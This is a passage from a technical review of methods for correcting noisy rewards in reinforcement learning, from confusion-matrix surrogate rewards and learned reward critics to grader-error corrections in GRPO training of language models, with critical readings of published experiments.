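For true rewards of 0 and 1, and an observed reward $\tilde r$, both surrogates come from a single formula:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

In the worked example, the correction subtracts 0.1 from every observed reward and divides the result by 0.7. This widens the gap between the average observations for a true 1 and a true 0 from 0.7 to 1, but it scales the noise by the same factor, so it adds no information. In a continuing task, such noise does not change the best policy, so an agent with enough data would find that policy with or without the correction. Two-value rewards are common because many tasks either succeed or fail. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies the same kind of noise model to right-or-wrong rewards for language models.

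The shift matters when the policy affects how long an episode lasts. In the maze described earlier, with $e_+ = 0.2$ and $e_- = 0.3$, false rewards for wandering keep the agent away from the exit. The correction turns an observed reward of 1 into 1.4 and an observed reward of 0 into −0.6. Wandering then averages $0.3 \times 1.4 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0$ per step and exiting averages 1, so the agent heads for the exit.

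Correction can also change which policy looks best when error rates differ between actions, as Gajane and colleagues allow. Suppose 80 per cent of users click on one advertisement and 50 per cent on another, but the network loses half the clicks on the first. The observed rates are then 40 and 50 per cent, so an uncorrected system shows the less popular advertisement. Counting each recorded click on the first advertisement as two restores its rate to 80 per cent.

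Rescaling rewards can change how fast a practical algorithm finds the best policy, even when it doesn't change which policy is best, because learning rates and starting values work better with some reward sizes than others. Designers could get the same speedup by tuning the reward scale, without estimating error rates.

*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a random reward, drawn from those observed across all states and actions, from each observed reward. When rewards take only two values, the average result is the true reward times $1-e_+-e_-$, plus a constant, so the method needs no confusion matrix. The paper's proof that the agent finds the optimal policy treats the constant as harmless, which is safe only if the policy can't change the length of an episode. If every step of a balancing task has a true reward of 1, subtracting the full random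 reward leaves an average of 0, so the agent has no reason to keep balancing. The paper's experiments subtracted only a fifth of the random reward.

### Estimating the matrix by majority vote

When nobody knows the error rates, Wang and colleagues estimate them during training. They use the procedure described earlier, a majority vote that takes the most common observed reward for each action in each state as the true one. The estimated probability of observing value $R_j$ when the true value is $R_i$ is

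$$\tilde c_{ij} = \frac{\text{observations of } R_j \text{ where the most common value is } R_i}{\text{all observations where the most common value is } R_i}$$

The agent inverts this matrix to get surrogate rewards and keeps updating it as more observations arrive.

Suppose an agent has ten combinations of state and action, three with a true reward of 1 and seven with a true reward of 0, and tries each 100 times with the sensor from the worked example. It should see about 60 zeros among the 300 observations of true 1s and about 70 ones among the 700 observations of true 0s. The most common observed reward for each combination is the true one, so the estimated error rates are about 60/300 = 0.2 and 70/700 = 0.1, which match the sensor's true rates.

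With few visits, the method underestimates the noise. After one visit to each combination, the only observation is also the most common one, so no observation differs from it and the estimated error rates are zero. After three visits, wrong observations sometimes outnumber right ones, and the estimates for a large set with the same mix of rewards are about 0.16 and 0.09.

The more fundamental reason for needing at least three visits is that two independent noisy labels per example are not enough to work out the error rates. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on training classifiers with few labels, sets out a proof. Two labels yield only two useful numbers, how often a label is positive and how often both are, but there are three unknowns: the two error rates and the share of examples that are truly positive. Three labels narrow the answer to two solutions that differ only in swapping the true 0s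 and 1s. In the example above, error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 with 30 per cent true 1s produce the same data as error rates of 0.9 and 0.8 with 70 per cent true 1s.

Majority voting assumes that the most common observed reward is the true one. When that assumption is false, more visits make the vote more likely to choose the wrong reward. The method also requires true rewards that don't vary between visits, because it treats real variation as sensor error.

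The method can handle error rates that change over time if the agent discards old observations. In a small test environment where one state gave a reward of 1 and the others gave 0, Wang and colleagues changed the rates three times over 70,000 steps, keeping them between 0.1 and 0.3, and the estimates adjusted. They also suggest using a separate matrix for each state if the noise differs between states. The convergence result still holds if the defender knows these matrices, but estimating them leaves less data for each one. Separate matrices don't help against consistently false rewards, as in the example with ten actions, because most of the observed rewards are then false.

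The method has an optional setting, $\eta$, that mixes corrected and uncorrected rewards, which reduces variance but adds some bias. The paper's main text defines $\eta$ as the weight on the uncorrected reward, but its algorithm uses $\eta$ as the weight on the corrected one. The experiments use $\eta = 1$, which makes sense only under the algorithm's definition, because under the main text's definition it would turn the correction off.

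### CartPole and Pendulum

The experiments date from 2018 and use small tasks that were standard at the time. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for every step, up to 200 steps. Wang and colleagues replaced some of these rewards with −1 and trained five algorithms for 10,000 steps each: Q-learning, its close relative SARSA, the deep Q-network (DQN), a variant called dueling DQN, and the cross-entropy method, which samples many policies and moves towards the best ones. To estimate the error rates, they grouped the cart's possible situations into 80 states. Wang and colleagues report these average scores over the last 30 episodes:

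| Algorithm | 30% noise: no correction | Known rates | Estimated rates | 70% noise: no correction | Known rates | Estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 134.9 | 149.3 | 161.1 | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 28.8 | 85.9 | 82.2 | 19.2 | 87.1 | 83.0 |
| SARSA | 144.4 | 152.4 | 159.6 | 12.6 | 151.4 | 174.4 |
| DQN | 173.4 | 175.3 | 186.7 | 17.2 | 185.8 | 189.3 |
| Dueling DQN | 168.6 | 198.7 | 200.0 | 11.8 | 195.2 | 191.3 |

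The average observed reward explains the collapse at 70 per cent noise. When a share $\omega$ of the rewards is changed from 1 to −1, the average reward per step is $1-2\omega$. At 30 per cent noise this is 0.4, so keeping the pole up still increases the total observed reward. At 70 per cent it is −0.4, so the agent maximises the observed reward by dropping the pole at once. At 10 per cent noise there was little to correct, and the correction sometimes coincided with lower scores. Dueling DQN scored 187.8 without it, 181.4 with known rates and 185.6 with estimated ones.

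The scores at 70 per cent noise with estimated rates are puzzling. Most rewards observed for each state and action should be −1, so the majority vote should take −1 as the true reward, and the corrected reward should also average −1. An agent trained on that reward should drop the pole, yet four of the five algorithms scored above 170. The paper doesn't explain this, so these scores are weak evidence that majority voting works when most observations are wrong.

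Wang and colleagues also compared their correction with averaging recent rewards, which reduces variance but not bias. At 70 per cent noise, DQN scored 15.6 with averaging alone, 189.3 with the correction alone, and 195.9 with both.

In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright and holds it there, for rewards between about −16 and 0. Wang and colleagues divided the rewards into 17 intervals and the pendulum's positions and speeds into 16,000 states. At 30 per cent noise, the NAF algorithm scored −4.52 without correction, −1.15 with correction using known noise rates and −1.36 using estimated ones. At 70 per cent noise, it scored −7.35 without correction and −2.26 with known rates. Wang and colleagues reported no score for estimated rates at that noise level.

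### Atari games

For the larger tests, Wang and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used algorithm, on seven Atari video games, for 50 million steps on most of them. Almost no screen appears twice in these games, so the agent can't observe one state repeatedly. The researchers instead treated each batch of 32 neighbouring frames as a single state and kept the latest 1,000 batches. The vote assumes that each state has one true reward, but the true reward can change within a batch. If the agent scores one point in 32 frames, the most common reward is 0 and the point looks like an error.

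These are the scores at 30 per cent noise:

| Game | No correction | Known rates | Estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 538.2 | 1668.6 | 1542.9 |
| Carnival | 919.9 | 4220.1 | 4094.3 |
| Phoenix | 2600.3 | 4171.6 | 2589.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1109.6 | 1470.3 | 1591.2 |
| Seaquest | 408.7 | 727.8 | 262.4 |

Compared with no correction, correcting with estimated rates lowered the agent's score in Seaquest from 408.7 to 262.4 and very slightly lowered it in Phoenix. Correcting with known rates raised the score in all five games at this noise level, but at 10 per cent noise it lowered the score in Alien from 1835.1 to 1737.0.

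In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report average improvements of 84.6 per cent at 10 per cent noise and 80.8 per cent at 30 per cent noise, both with estimated rates. The second figure compares total points across all five games, so games with large point gains dominate it. Carnival accounts for about 70 per cent of the gain, and without it the improvement falls to about 29 per cent. Adding up the published scores at 10 per cent noise gives an improvement of 82 per cent, slightly below the abstract's figure.

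Most of these games have rewards of only 0 and 1, so with known error rates the correction just rescales and shifts them. The shift may explain much of the benefit. If 30 per cent of zeros show up as ones and 30 per cent of ones as zeros, the agent receives an average of 0.3 per step just for staying alive, and scoring a point adds only 0.4 on average. The correction brings the average reward for staying alive back to 0 and the average gain from a point back to 1.

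Knowing the confusion matrix can help a lot in Pong, where the agent earns 1 for a point and −1 for missing the ball. Wang and colleagues swapped these two rewards at rates from 60 to 90 per cent, and PPO still learned to play well when the rates were known. At 90 per cent, an observed 1 nearly always means that the agent missed the ball, so a defender who knows the rate can easily undo the noise.

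Most of the smaller differences in these experiments don't mean much, because Wang and colleagues usually trained only three agents for each setting, each from a different random start, and their score tables don't show how much the results varied. (They plotted ten runs for CartPole; for Pendulum, the main text gives three and the appendix six.) The drop in Seaquest and some of the gains could be due to chance. The collapse of every CartPole algorithm at 70 per cent noise is too large and consistent to be chance.

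Wang, Guo and colleagues, who included two of the original authors, retested the correction in their work on weak supervision, using dueling DQN on CartPole with ten random starts. They kept the noise at 40 per cent or below, where staying upright remains the best policy. Corrected agents had lower average scores than uncorrected ones at three of the four noise levels, though the differences were within the variation between runs. At 40 per cent noise, for example, the scores were 179.2 and 185.5. But the corrected agents learned faster at every level. At 40 per cent, they took 126 episodes to complete 10,000 steps, against 163 without correction, because they kept the pole up for longer. Subtracting random rewards took only 107 episodes, and at lower noise levels it was faster than training on the true rewards. Removing noise can't explain that, and the researchers suggest that better reward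 scaling and extra exploration may have helped.

According to the same paper, estimating a confusion matrix is inefficient when there are many states and actions, and errors in the estimate can build up over a sequence of decisions. Even with the true matrix, surrogate rewards did worse than plain PPO in two of four simulated robot tasks in a 2025 retest by Chen and colleagues.

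## Predicting the clean reward with a learned model

The surrogate reward depends only on the number the agent has just observed. An observed 2 gets the same correction in every room, even one where a hundred earlier visits showed a 0. A learned reward model uses those earlier visits. It is usually a neural network that predicts the reward from the agent's state, and the agent trains on the prediction. Neural networks give similar outputs for similar inputs, so this approach can also work in tasks where the agent almost never sees the same state twice.

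### Averages reduce variance but keep bias

The simplest reward model predicts the average observed reward for each situation. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Romoff, Henderson and colleagues trained a network to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the observed reward. The mean minimises the average squared error, so with enough data the prediction approaches this average. The agent then uses the prediction instead of the observed reward when it updates its estimates of future returns.

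For small tasks, where the agent can keep a table of averages, they showed how much this helps. After $N$ independent observations of the same state, action and next state, the estimate $\hat R$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{N}$$

The agent's update also includes the estimated value of the next state. The update's total variance is sure to fall unless high rewards tend to come with low next-state values. An ordinary agent with a small learning rate also averages its rewards over time, so the estimator's main benefit is faster learning. In a chain of five states where rewards appeared only half the time, the estimator let the agent learn accurate values at higher learning rates.

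Romoff and colleagues then added noise to the rewards in four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a one-legged robot, HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two legs, and Reacher is an arm that must touch a target. They compared their estimator with PPO and with a variant of PPO that learns to predict rewards but doesn't train on the predictions. With bell-curve noise that averages to zero, the estimator beat the better baseline on every task and at every noise level. Without noise, it did about 8 per cent worse on average.

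Some of the reported gains look larger than they are because Romoff and colleagues divided each gain by the baseline's lead over a random policy, which is tiny when the baseline has learned almost nothing. In the Atari game Pong, a reported gain of almost 1,900 per cent was a rise in the average score from −20.4 to −15.1, where −21 is the worst possible. The results in Breakout are more convincing. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, a standard agent scored 6.9 and the same agent with the estimator scored 209.7. Without noise, the standard agent scored 252.2.

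Besides Gaussian noise, Romoff and colleagues tested replacing some rewards with zeros or with random numbers between −1 and 1. None of this noise could change which policy was best, because the average observed reward was always a positive multiple of the true one. The estimator helped little when zeros replaced up to 80 per cent of the MuJoCo rewards, probably because so few of its training examples then showed the true reward.

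Predicting the average reward can't correct noise that changes which policy is best. With the faulty kitchen sensor described earlier, 100 visits cut the variance of the estimate from 0.96 to below 0.01, but the estimate stays centred on 0.8 instead of 2, so the robot still prefers the hall, and more data makes that mistake more certain.

### Moving a reward back to its interval

Chen and colleagues use the most common observed reward instead of the average. Their distributional reward critic is a network that divides the possible rewards into intervals and predicts the probability of each. "Critic" is the usual name for a network that evaluates behaviour instead of choosing actions. An earlier version, Chen, Zhu and Perrault's *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024), contains the proofs. In that version, the network takes the state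 and action as inputs, and the 2025 version adds the next state.

The noise model extends the confusion matrix to rewards that can take any value in a range. Divide the range from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$ into $n_r$ intervals of equal width $\ell$, numbered from 0. A true reward $r$ lies in interval $y = \lfloor (r - r_{\min})/\ell \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The noise draws a new interval $\tilde y$ with the probabilities in row $y$ of the confusion matrix and moves the reward by a whole number of widths:

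$$\tilde r = r + \ell\,(\tilde y - y)$$

The reward keeps its position within the interval, so a reward near the top of one interval lands near the top of another.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 5, in five intervals of width 1. Half the time, the noise moves the reward to an interval drawn at random from all five. The reward therefore stays in its own interval with probability 0.6 and lands in each of the others with probability 0.1. Two actions have nearly equal true rewards:

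| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| True interval | 1 | 2 |
| Possible observations | 0.9, 1.9, 2.9, 3.9, 4.9 | 0.1, 1.1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.1 |
| Average observation | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Most common observation | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The averages rank the actions in the wrong order. On average, the noise shifts each interval towards the middle of the range but preserves differences within it. The average observation therefore drops by 0.5 when the true reward rises from one interval into the next. An agent trained on perfect estimates of these averages would choose action A.

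Now suppose the agent takes action B and observes 4.1, which is in interval 4. The critic has learned from earlier observations that interval 2 has probability 0.6 in this situation. It takes the most probable interval, $\hat y = 2$, and moves the observed reward there:

$$\hat r = \tilde r + \ell\,(\hat y - \tilde y) = 4.1 + 1 \times (2 - 4) = 2.1$$

An observed 0.1 would move up two intervals and also become 2.1. Every observation of action B leads to the same corrected reward, so the method removes variance as well as bias, whereas surrogate rewards remove only the bias.

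The 2024 version trains the critic with cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the critic gave to the interval that the agent then observed. The average loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Chen and colleagues proved that a flexible enough network recovers every true reward exactly, given the intervals and unlimited samples of each state and action, if the true interval is always the most common one. In the MuJoCo tasks, the agent rarely visits the same state twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar states, which the proof doesn't cover.

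Ordinary cross-entropy ignores the order of the intervals, so it penalises mistaking interval 2 for interval 3 as much as mistaking it for interval 15. The 2025 version uses an ordinal cross-entropy, which penalises a prediction more the further it falls from the observed interval. This suits rewards, because a small error in the reward usually does less harm than a large one. But weighting errors by distance can shift the predicted probabilities away from the observed frequencies, so the proof for ordinary cross-entropy doesn't automatically apply to the ordinal version.

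### Finding the intervals from the data

A defender rarely knows how many intervals the noise uses, and a wrong guess can cause errors even when the critic's predictions are right. With four intervals of width 1.25 in the example, the true reward of 2.1 falls in interval 1 and the observed reward of 4.1 in interval 3. The corrected reward is then $4.1 - 2 \times 1.25 = 1.6$, which is 0.5 too low. Ten intervals would give the right answer, because ten is a multiple of the five that the noise uses, but the critic would have fewer examples of each interval to learn from.

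The critic's loss can be used to find the number of intervals. Merging intervals makes the observed interval easier to predict, so using too few lowers the loss. For action B, the lowest possible average loss with one to five intervals is 0, 0.50, 0.80, 1.09 and 1.23. It stays at 1.23 if the critic uses more, because the extra intervals are empty. Chen and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the lowest possible loss never falls as the number of intervals rises to the true number, and stays constant beyond it.

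In practice, the method trains several critics at once, each with a different number of intervals. After each round of training, it compares how much the loss rises from one critic to the next and records a vote for the critic at which the increases stop shrinking. Older votes count for less, and the critic with the most votes supplies the corrections. This point is less clear with limited data, because a critic with many intervals can memorise individual noisy rewards, which lowers its training loss without improving its predictions.

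The range of rewards also has to be estimated from the data. The 2024 version sets it from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all rewards observed so far, so that a few extreme readings can't stretch the intervals. The 2025 version uses the 1st and 99th percentiles of rewards from the latest 20 rounds. A moving window helps because the agent's rewards change as it improves, so its early rewards may not reflect the range it now encounters.

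### When the most common reading is wrong

The method depends on the true interval being the most common one. The 2024 version states this assumption and calls it "mode-preserving", since the mode of a set of numbers is its most frequent value. The 2025 abstract describes the noise only as unknown and more general than in earlier work, but a critic that picks the most probable interval still depends on this assumption.

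If the assumption is false, correction can make the rewards worse. Suppose action B, whose true reward is 2.1, now shows 4.1 in 40 per cent of cases, 2.1 in 30 per cent, and each of the other three values in 10 per cent. The average observation is 2.7, which is 0.6 too high. The critic correctly learns that interval 4 is the most common, so it turns every observation into 4.1, including the accurate ones, and the error grows from 0.6 to 2. It would also turn every reading from the faulty kitchen sensor into 0, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected average. In the shower example from Everitt and colleagues, it would change nothing, because all the readings agree.

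Like the majority vote, the critic treats real variation as noise. If an action truly earns 4 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, it is worth 1.6 on average, but the critic would change each 4 to 0, so the agent would instead choose an action that always earns 1. Romoff and colleagues' estimator would learn the correct average.

### Experiments on simulated robots

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on the same four MuJoCo tasks, with 6, 10 or 16 intervals and four noise levels of up to 70 per cent. They trained agents from 50 random starts in each of the 48 resulting settings. Their methods won or tied in 44 settings, while the best baseline did so in 11 according to the abstract and 12 according to the main text. The 2024 version used ten random starts and counted any score of at least 95 per cent of the winner's as a tie. In that version, the critic won or tied in 35 of the 48 settings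 when given the range and number of intervals, and in 33 when it had to estimate them. The best baseline did so in 12.

Such counts don't show how large the differences were, and two of the four tasks are weak tests of reward recovery. The 2024 version gives PPO's scores with clean rewards and with completely random ones:

| Task | Clean rewards | Completely random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1844.2 | 1089.7 |
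| HalfCheetah | 1948.5 | −365.6 |
| Walker2d | 1286.6 | 756.7 |
| Reacher | −5.1 | −129.9 |

In Hopper and Walker2d, agents trained on random rewards still earned almost 60 per cent of the clean score. Chen and colleagues explain that these rewards were positive on average, so agents learned to stay upright for longer. Agents cannot raise their score this way in HalfCheetah or Reacher.

In Hopper, PPO did better with mildly noisy rewards than with clean ones, which Chen and colleagues attribute to extra exploration. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to clean rewards early in training to encourage exploration, then gradually reduces the noise to zero. So a higher score in a task like Hopper doesn't always mean the rewards were more accurate.

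In Hopper with 5 or 10 true intervals, the critic did best when it used the same number. In theory, multiples of that number should work equally well with unlimited data, but they almost always did worse. With 20 true intervals, performance began to fall before the critic reached 20 intervals. Using more intervals leaves fewer examples in each, which seems to hurt performance more than the added precision helps.

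On HalfCheetah, the critic that knew the intervals sometimes did worse than the one that had to estimate them. Chen and colleagues found that the first critic's loss was very low and that the true rewards were concentrated in a few intervals. They suspect that this critic had begun to predict the same interval for every situation. The agent would then have no incentive to reach a higher interval, so it would stop producing the experience that could correct the critic. They suggest that the other critic's wrong estimates may have helped it avoid this problem by making the agent's early behaviour more random. Rebalancing the training examples is harder here than in ordinary classification because the true labels are hidden.

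The advantage was smaller under noise that doesn't follow the interval model. The 2024 version tested bell-curve noise and two kinds of random replacement. The critic won or tied in 27 of 48 settings, and Romoff and colleagues' estimator did so in 24. Bell-curve noise suits both methods because its average and peak lie at the true reward. Chen and colleagues report in the 2025 abstract that their methods do as well as existing ones or better when rewards are clean, so a defender unsure whether the rewards are noisy may lose little by using the critic.

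All the noise in these experiments was random, and it satisfied the critic's main assumption by a wide margin. At 70 per cent noise, if a corrupted reward is equally likely to land in any of 16 intervals, the true interval is still about eight times as likely as any other. An attacker would do better to move every altered reward to the same false interval. Altering slightly more than half the observations of an action would then make the critic predict the wrong interval for it. The attacker could also raise rewards from 2.1 to 2.9, which the critic would not correct because both values lie in the same interval. A later section covers attackers who respond to the agent's learning.

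### Why knowing the true matrix did not help

Chen and colleagues also retested the surrogate reward. In the MuJoCo tasks they gave it the true confusion matrix, because they saw no clear way to estimate one there. The surrogate reward still did worse than uncorrected PPO in HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

Extra variance is one likely reason. If corrupted rewards land in every interval with equal probability and a share $\omega$ of rewards is corrupted, inverting the matrix gives

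$$\hat r_i = \frac{R_i - \omega \bar R}{1-\omega}$$

where $R_i$ is the midpoint of the observed interval and $\bar R$ is the average of all the midpoints. As with two reward values, the correction only shifts and stretches the observed rewards, apart from rounding them to midpoints. At 70 per cent noise it makes the gaps between them more than three times as large, and the noise grows with them. *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the same trade-off between bias and variance applies to groups of agents that learn together.

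Rounding also removes differences between rewards in the same interval. The standard surrogate method has one value for each interval, so true rewards of 2.1 and 2.9 both become 2.5 on average. The uncorrected observations preserve that difference because the noise moves rewards by whole intervals. This matters most when nearly all of an agent's rewards fall in one or two intervals, as they seem to have done in HalfCheetah. There, PPO trained on uncorrected rewards could still learn from small improvements that the correction erased.

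In Walker2d, the noise also gave the robot an accidental bonus for staying upright, which the correction removes. But Hopper had the same kind of bonus, and the surrogate reward did no worse than PPO there, so the bonus can't be the whole explanation.

The smaller tasks in the 2024 version make the problem with variance easier to see. Scores closer to zero are better in Pendulum, and higher scores are better in CartPole, which here allows up to 500 steps:

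| Method | Pendulum, 50% noise | Pendulum, 70% | Pendulum, 90% | CartPole, 10% | CartPole, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −144.3 | −244.9 | −843.7 | 394 | 252 |
| Predicted average | −149.9 | −347.9 | −879.3 | 372 | 285 |
| Surrogate, true matrix | −184.4 | −215.7 | −1413.0 | 264 | 228 |
| Surrogate, estimated matrix | −167.3 | −422.3 | −992.9 | 340 | 252 |
| Critic, known intervals | −148.1 | −144.2 | −320.9 | 455 | 332 |
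| Critic, estimated intervals | −144.5 | −137.5 | −621.7 | not tested | not tested |

At 90 per cent noise in Pendulum, the surrogate reward formula makes the gaps between rewards ten times as large, and with the true matrix it scored far worse than no correction. Chen and colleagues say its results are weak because it uses only the observed reward, not the state or action. The critic combines evidence from many similar situations, so it can correct each reward without amplifying the noise.

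In Chen and colleagues' table, the critic with known intervals led in CartPole at all four noise levels from 10 to 40 per cent. In Pendulum, it came last at 10 and 30 per cent noise, though the differences were small, and had a clear advantage only at 70 per cent and above. The Pendulum results therefore don't support the paper's description of it as the best method at every noise level in both tasks.

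### Using known structure

Some later work relies on knowledge of the task or sensor instead of a more flexible reward model. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) studies tasks in which the reward depends on a sequence of events, such as collecting a parcel and then delivering it. A reward machine represents such a task as stages and rules for moving between them. The agent learns these stages from noisy sensors with fixed error rates, and it knows that success earns 1, a dead end earns −1 and an unfinished attempt earns 0. The agent does not need to predict a reward for every situation, but the method works only if the task has such stages and the sensor model is accurate.

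Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prepare for the worst reward in a set of plausible ones instead of trying to find the single true reward. They point out that many rewards in such a set differ only by potential-based shaping, so they rank all policies the same way. This observation could also help reward recovery, because a critic whose predictions differ from the true reward only by a shaping term has a large prediction error but does not harm the agent's choice of policy.

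Confusion matrices are still useful when the reward has only two values and a defender can measure the error rates. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies a confusion-matrix correction to agents that operate a computer. A vision model judges whether the agent has finished its task, and the method treats each verdict as a noisy reward.

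## Correcting unreliable graders in language model training

A grader can be a verifier, which as described earlier is a program that marks a language model's answers 1 for right or 0 for wrong, or it can be a second language model. In either case, the model in training writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with high marks more likely. A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. In the notation used earlier, the false-positive rate is $e_-$ and the false-negative rate is $e_+$.

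Programs that compare an answer with a stored solution mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the stored solution is 1/3. Language models used as graders more often err by accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on 500 maths problems, a rule-based checker had 10.4 per cent false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2 per cent false negatives and 33.6 per cent false positives. Tests for computer code also accept incorrect programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs.

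### Two ways to correct the marks

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. Their backward correction is the familiar surrogate reward, $\hat r = (\tilde r - e_-)/(1-e_+-e_-)$, applied to the observed mark $\tilde r$, so it requires both error rates. Their forward correction requires only the false-negative rate. In policy-gradient training, each answer pushes the model's parameters in the direction that makes the answer more likely, and a weight, normally the reward, sets the size of the push. The forward correction changes the weights so that the average push points the same way as it would with true marks. One choice that does this is

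$$w(\text{accepted}) = e_+ \qquad\text{and}\qquad w(\text{rejected}) = -(1-e_+)$$

A right answer then has an average weight of $(1-e_+)e_+ - e_+(1-e_+) = 0$, and a wrong answer has an average weight of $-(1-e_+-e_-)$. On average, training neither rewards nor penalizes right answers and makes wrong ones less likely, so the share of right answers grows.

These weights equal the observed mark minus the constant $1-e_+$. Subtracting a constant from every mark for a question changes how much the updates vary, but not their average. So on average this forward correction has the same effect as no correction, and the backward correction only multiplies the update by $1/(1-e_+-e_-)$. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate.

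To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck some of the answers the rule-based checker rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 60 answers out of 100, all of them correct, and the recheck suggests that a quarter of the 40 rejected answers were also correct. The checker has then rejected about 10 of 70 correct answers, a false-negative rate of about 14 per cent.

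According to *Checking the Checkers*, rechecking about a tenth of the rejections is enough. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward.

### Why group normalisation cancels the surrogate reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same question. If the marks in a group are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the weight of answer $i$ is its advantage:

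$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Now replace every mark with its surrogate reward. As the formula for $\hat r$ shows, this multiplies each mark by $a = 1/(1-e_+-e_-)$ and adds a constant $b$. The average becomes $a\mu + b$ and, if $a$ is positive, the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$. The new advantage is

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} = A_i$$

So the correction has no effect. To check this with numbers, take four answers with marks of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and error rates of $e_+ = 0.2$ and $e_- = 0.1$:

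| | Accepted answer | Each rejected answer | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed marks | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 and −0.58 |
| Surrogate rewards | 1.286 | −0.143 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1.73 and −0.58 |

*Noise-corrected GRPO* states the same result. In practice, GRPO adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not quite exact. If the error rates add up to more than 1, $a$ is negative and the correction reverses the sign of every advantage, as a defender would want with a grader that is usually wrong.

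The cancellation doesn't mean that GRPO is immune to noise. *Noise-corrected GRPO* shows that random errors multiply the average update for a question by

$$(1-e_+-e_-)\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{observed}}}$$

where the two standard deviations are those of the true and observed marks. With the error rates above, a question that the model answers correctly half the time keeps about 70 per cent of its update. A question that it gets right once in a hundred tries keeps only 23 per cent, because false positives far outnumber the rare successes.

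### Variants in which the correction survives

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The four marks then have advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, and the correction divides both by 0.7, giving 1.07 and −0.36. This scaling matters because training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Noise weakens the reward's effect on the update but not the penalty's, and the correction restores the balance. With plain gradient steps, a designer could get the same result without the correction by multiplying the penalty by 0.7 and dividing the learning rate by 0.7.

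The penalty also explains an apparent disagreement about whether noise lowers the accuracy that training finally reaches. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study GRPO without the penalty. If $p$ is the model's probability of giving a wrong answer and $\eta$ is the learning rate, they show that in a simplified model

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma_{\text{observed}}}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = 1-e_+-e_-$$

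When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise only slows this. When $J$ is zero, the model drifts, and when $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues saw the same change at zero when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python. *Noise-corrected GRPO* includes the penalty and proves that noise lowers the final accuracy, because training stops where the weakened reward balances the penalty.

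For ordinary GRPO, *Noise-corrected GRPO* corrects the marks and then changes the divisor. It estimates the variance of the true marks by taking the variance of the surrogate rewards and subtracting the part that the errors added:

$$Z = \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,e_+(1-e_+) + (1-\bar r)\,e_-(1-e_-)}{(1-e_+-e_-)^2}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average surrogate reward in the group. Dividing by $\sqrt Z$ instead of the standard deviation of the surrogate rewards gives the four answers advantages of 1.97 and −0.66.

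This estimate is unreliable in small groups. If the grader accepts one answer out of 16, $Z$ is about −0.05, because a false-positive rate of 10 per cent would produce more than one acceptance even if every answer were wrong. The algorithm then replaces $Z$ with a small positive number, which determines the size of the update. The update can be very large even if the only accepted answer was a grading error.

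The correction also survives if error rates differ between answers in the same group, for example because the checker often rejects fractions but rarely rejects decimals. Under GRPO, it does not survive if the rates differ only between questions, because all the answers in a group then share the same pair of rates. It usually survives when rewards take more than two values. In the robot example, the surrogates for 0, 1 and 2 were 0, 1 and 5, which cannot be produced from the original values by multiplying and shifting. A method can also apply its correction after normalising, which is what *Checking the Checkers* says the corrections in this literature do.

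### Gains with known and estimated error rates

*Noise-corrected GRPO* first tests its method by flipping correct marks at known rates. The tasks are GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a harder set. These are some of the accuracies with Dr. GRPO, in per cent:

| Model and task | False positives | False negatives | Training on true marks | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
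| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10% | 20% | 74.33 | 69.40 | 71.17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40% | 50% | 74.33 | 48.38 | 56.34 |
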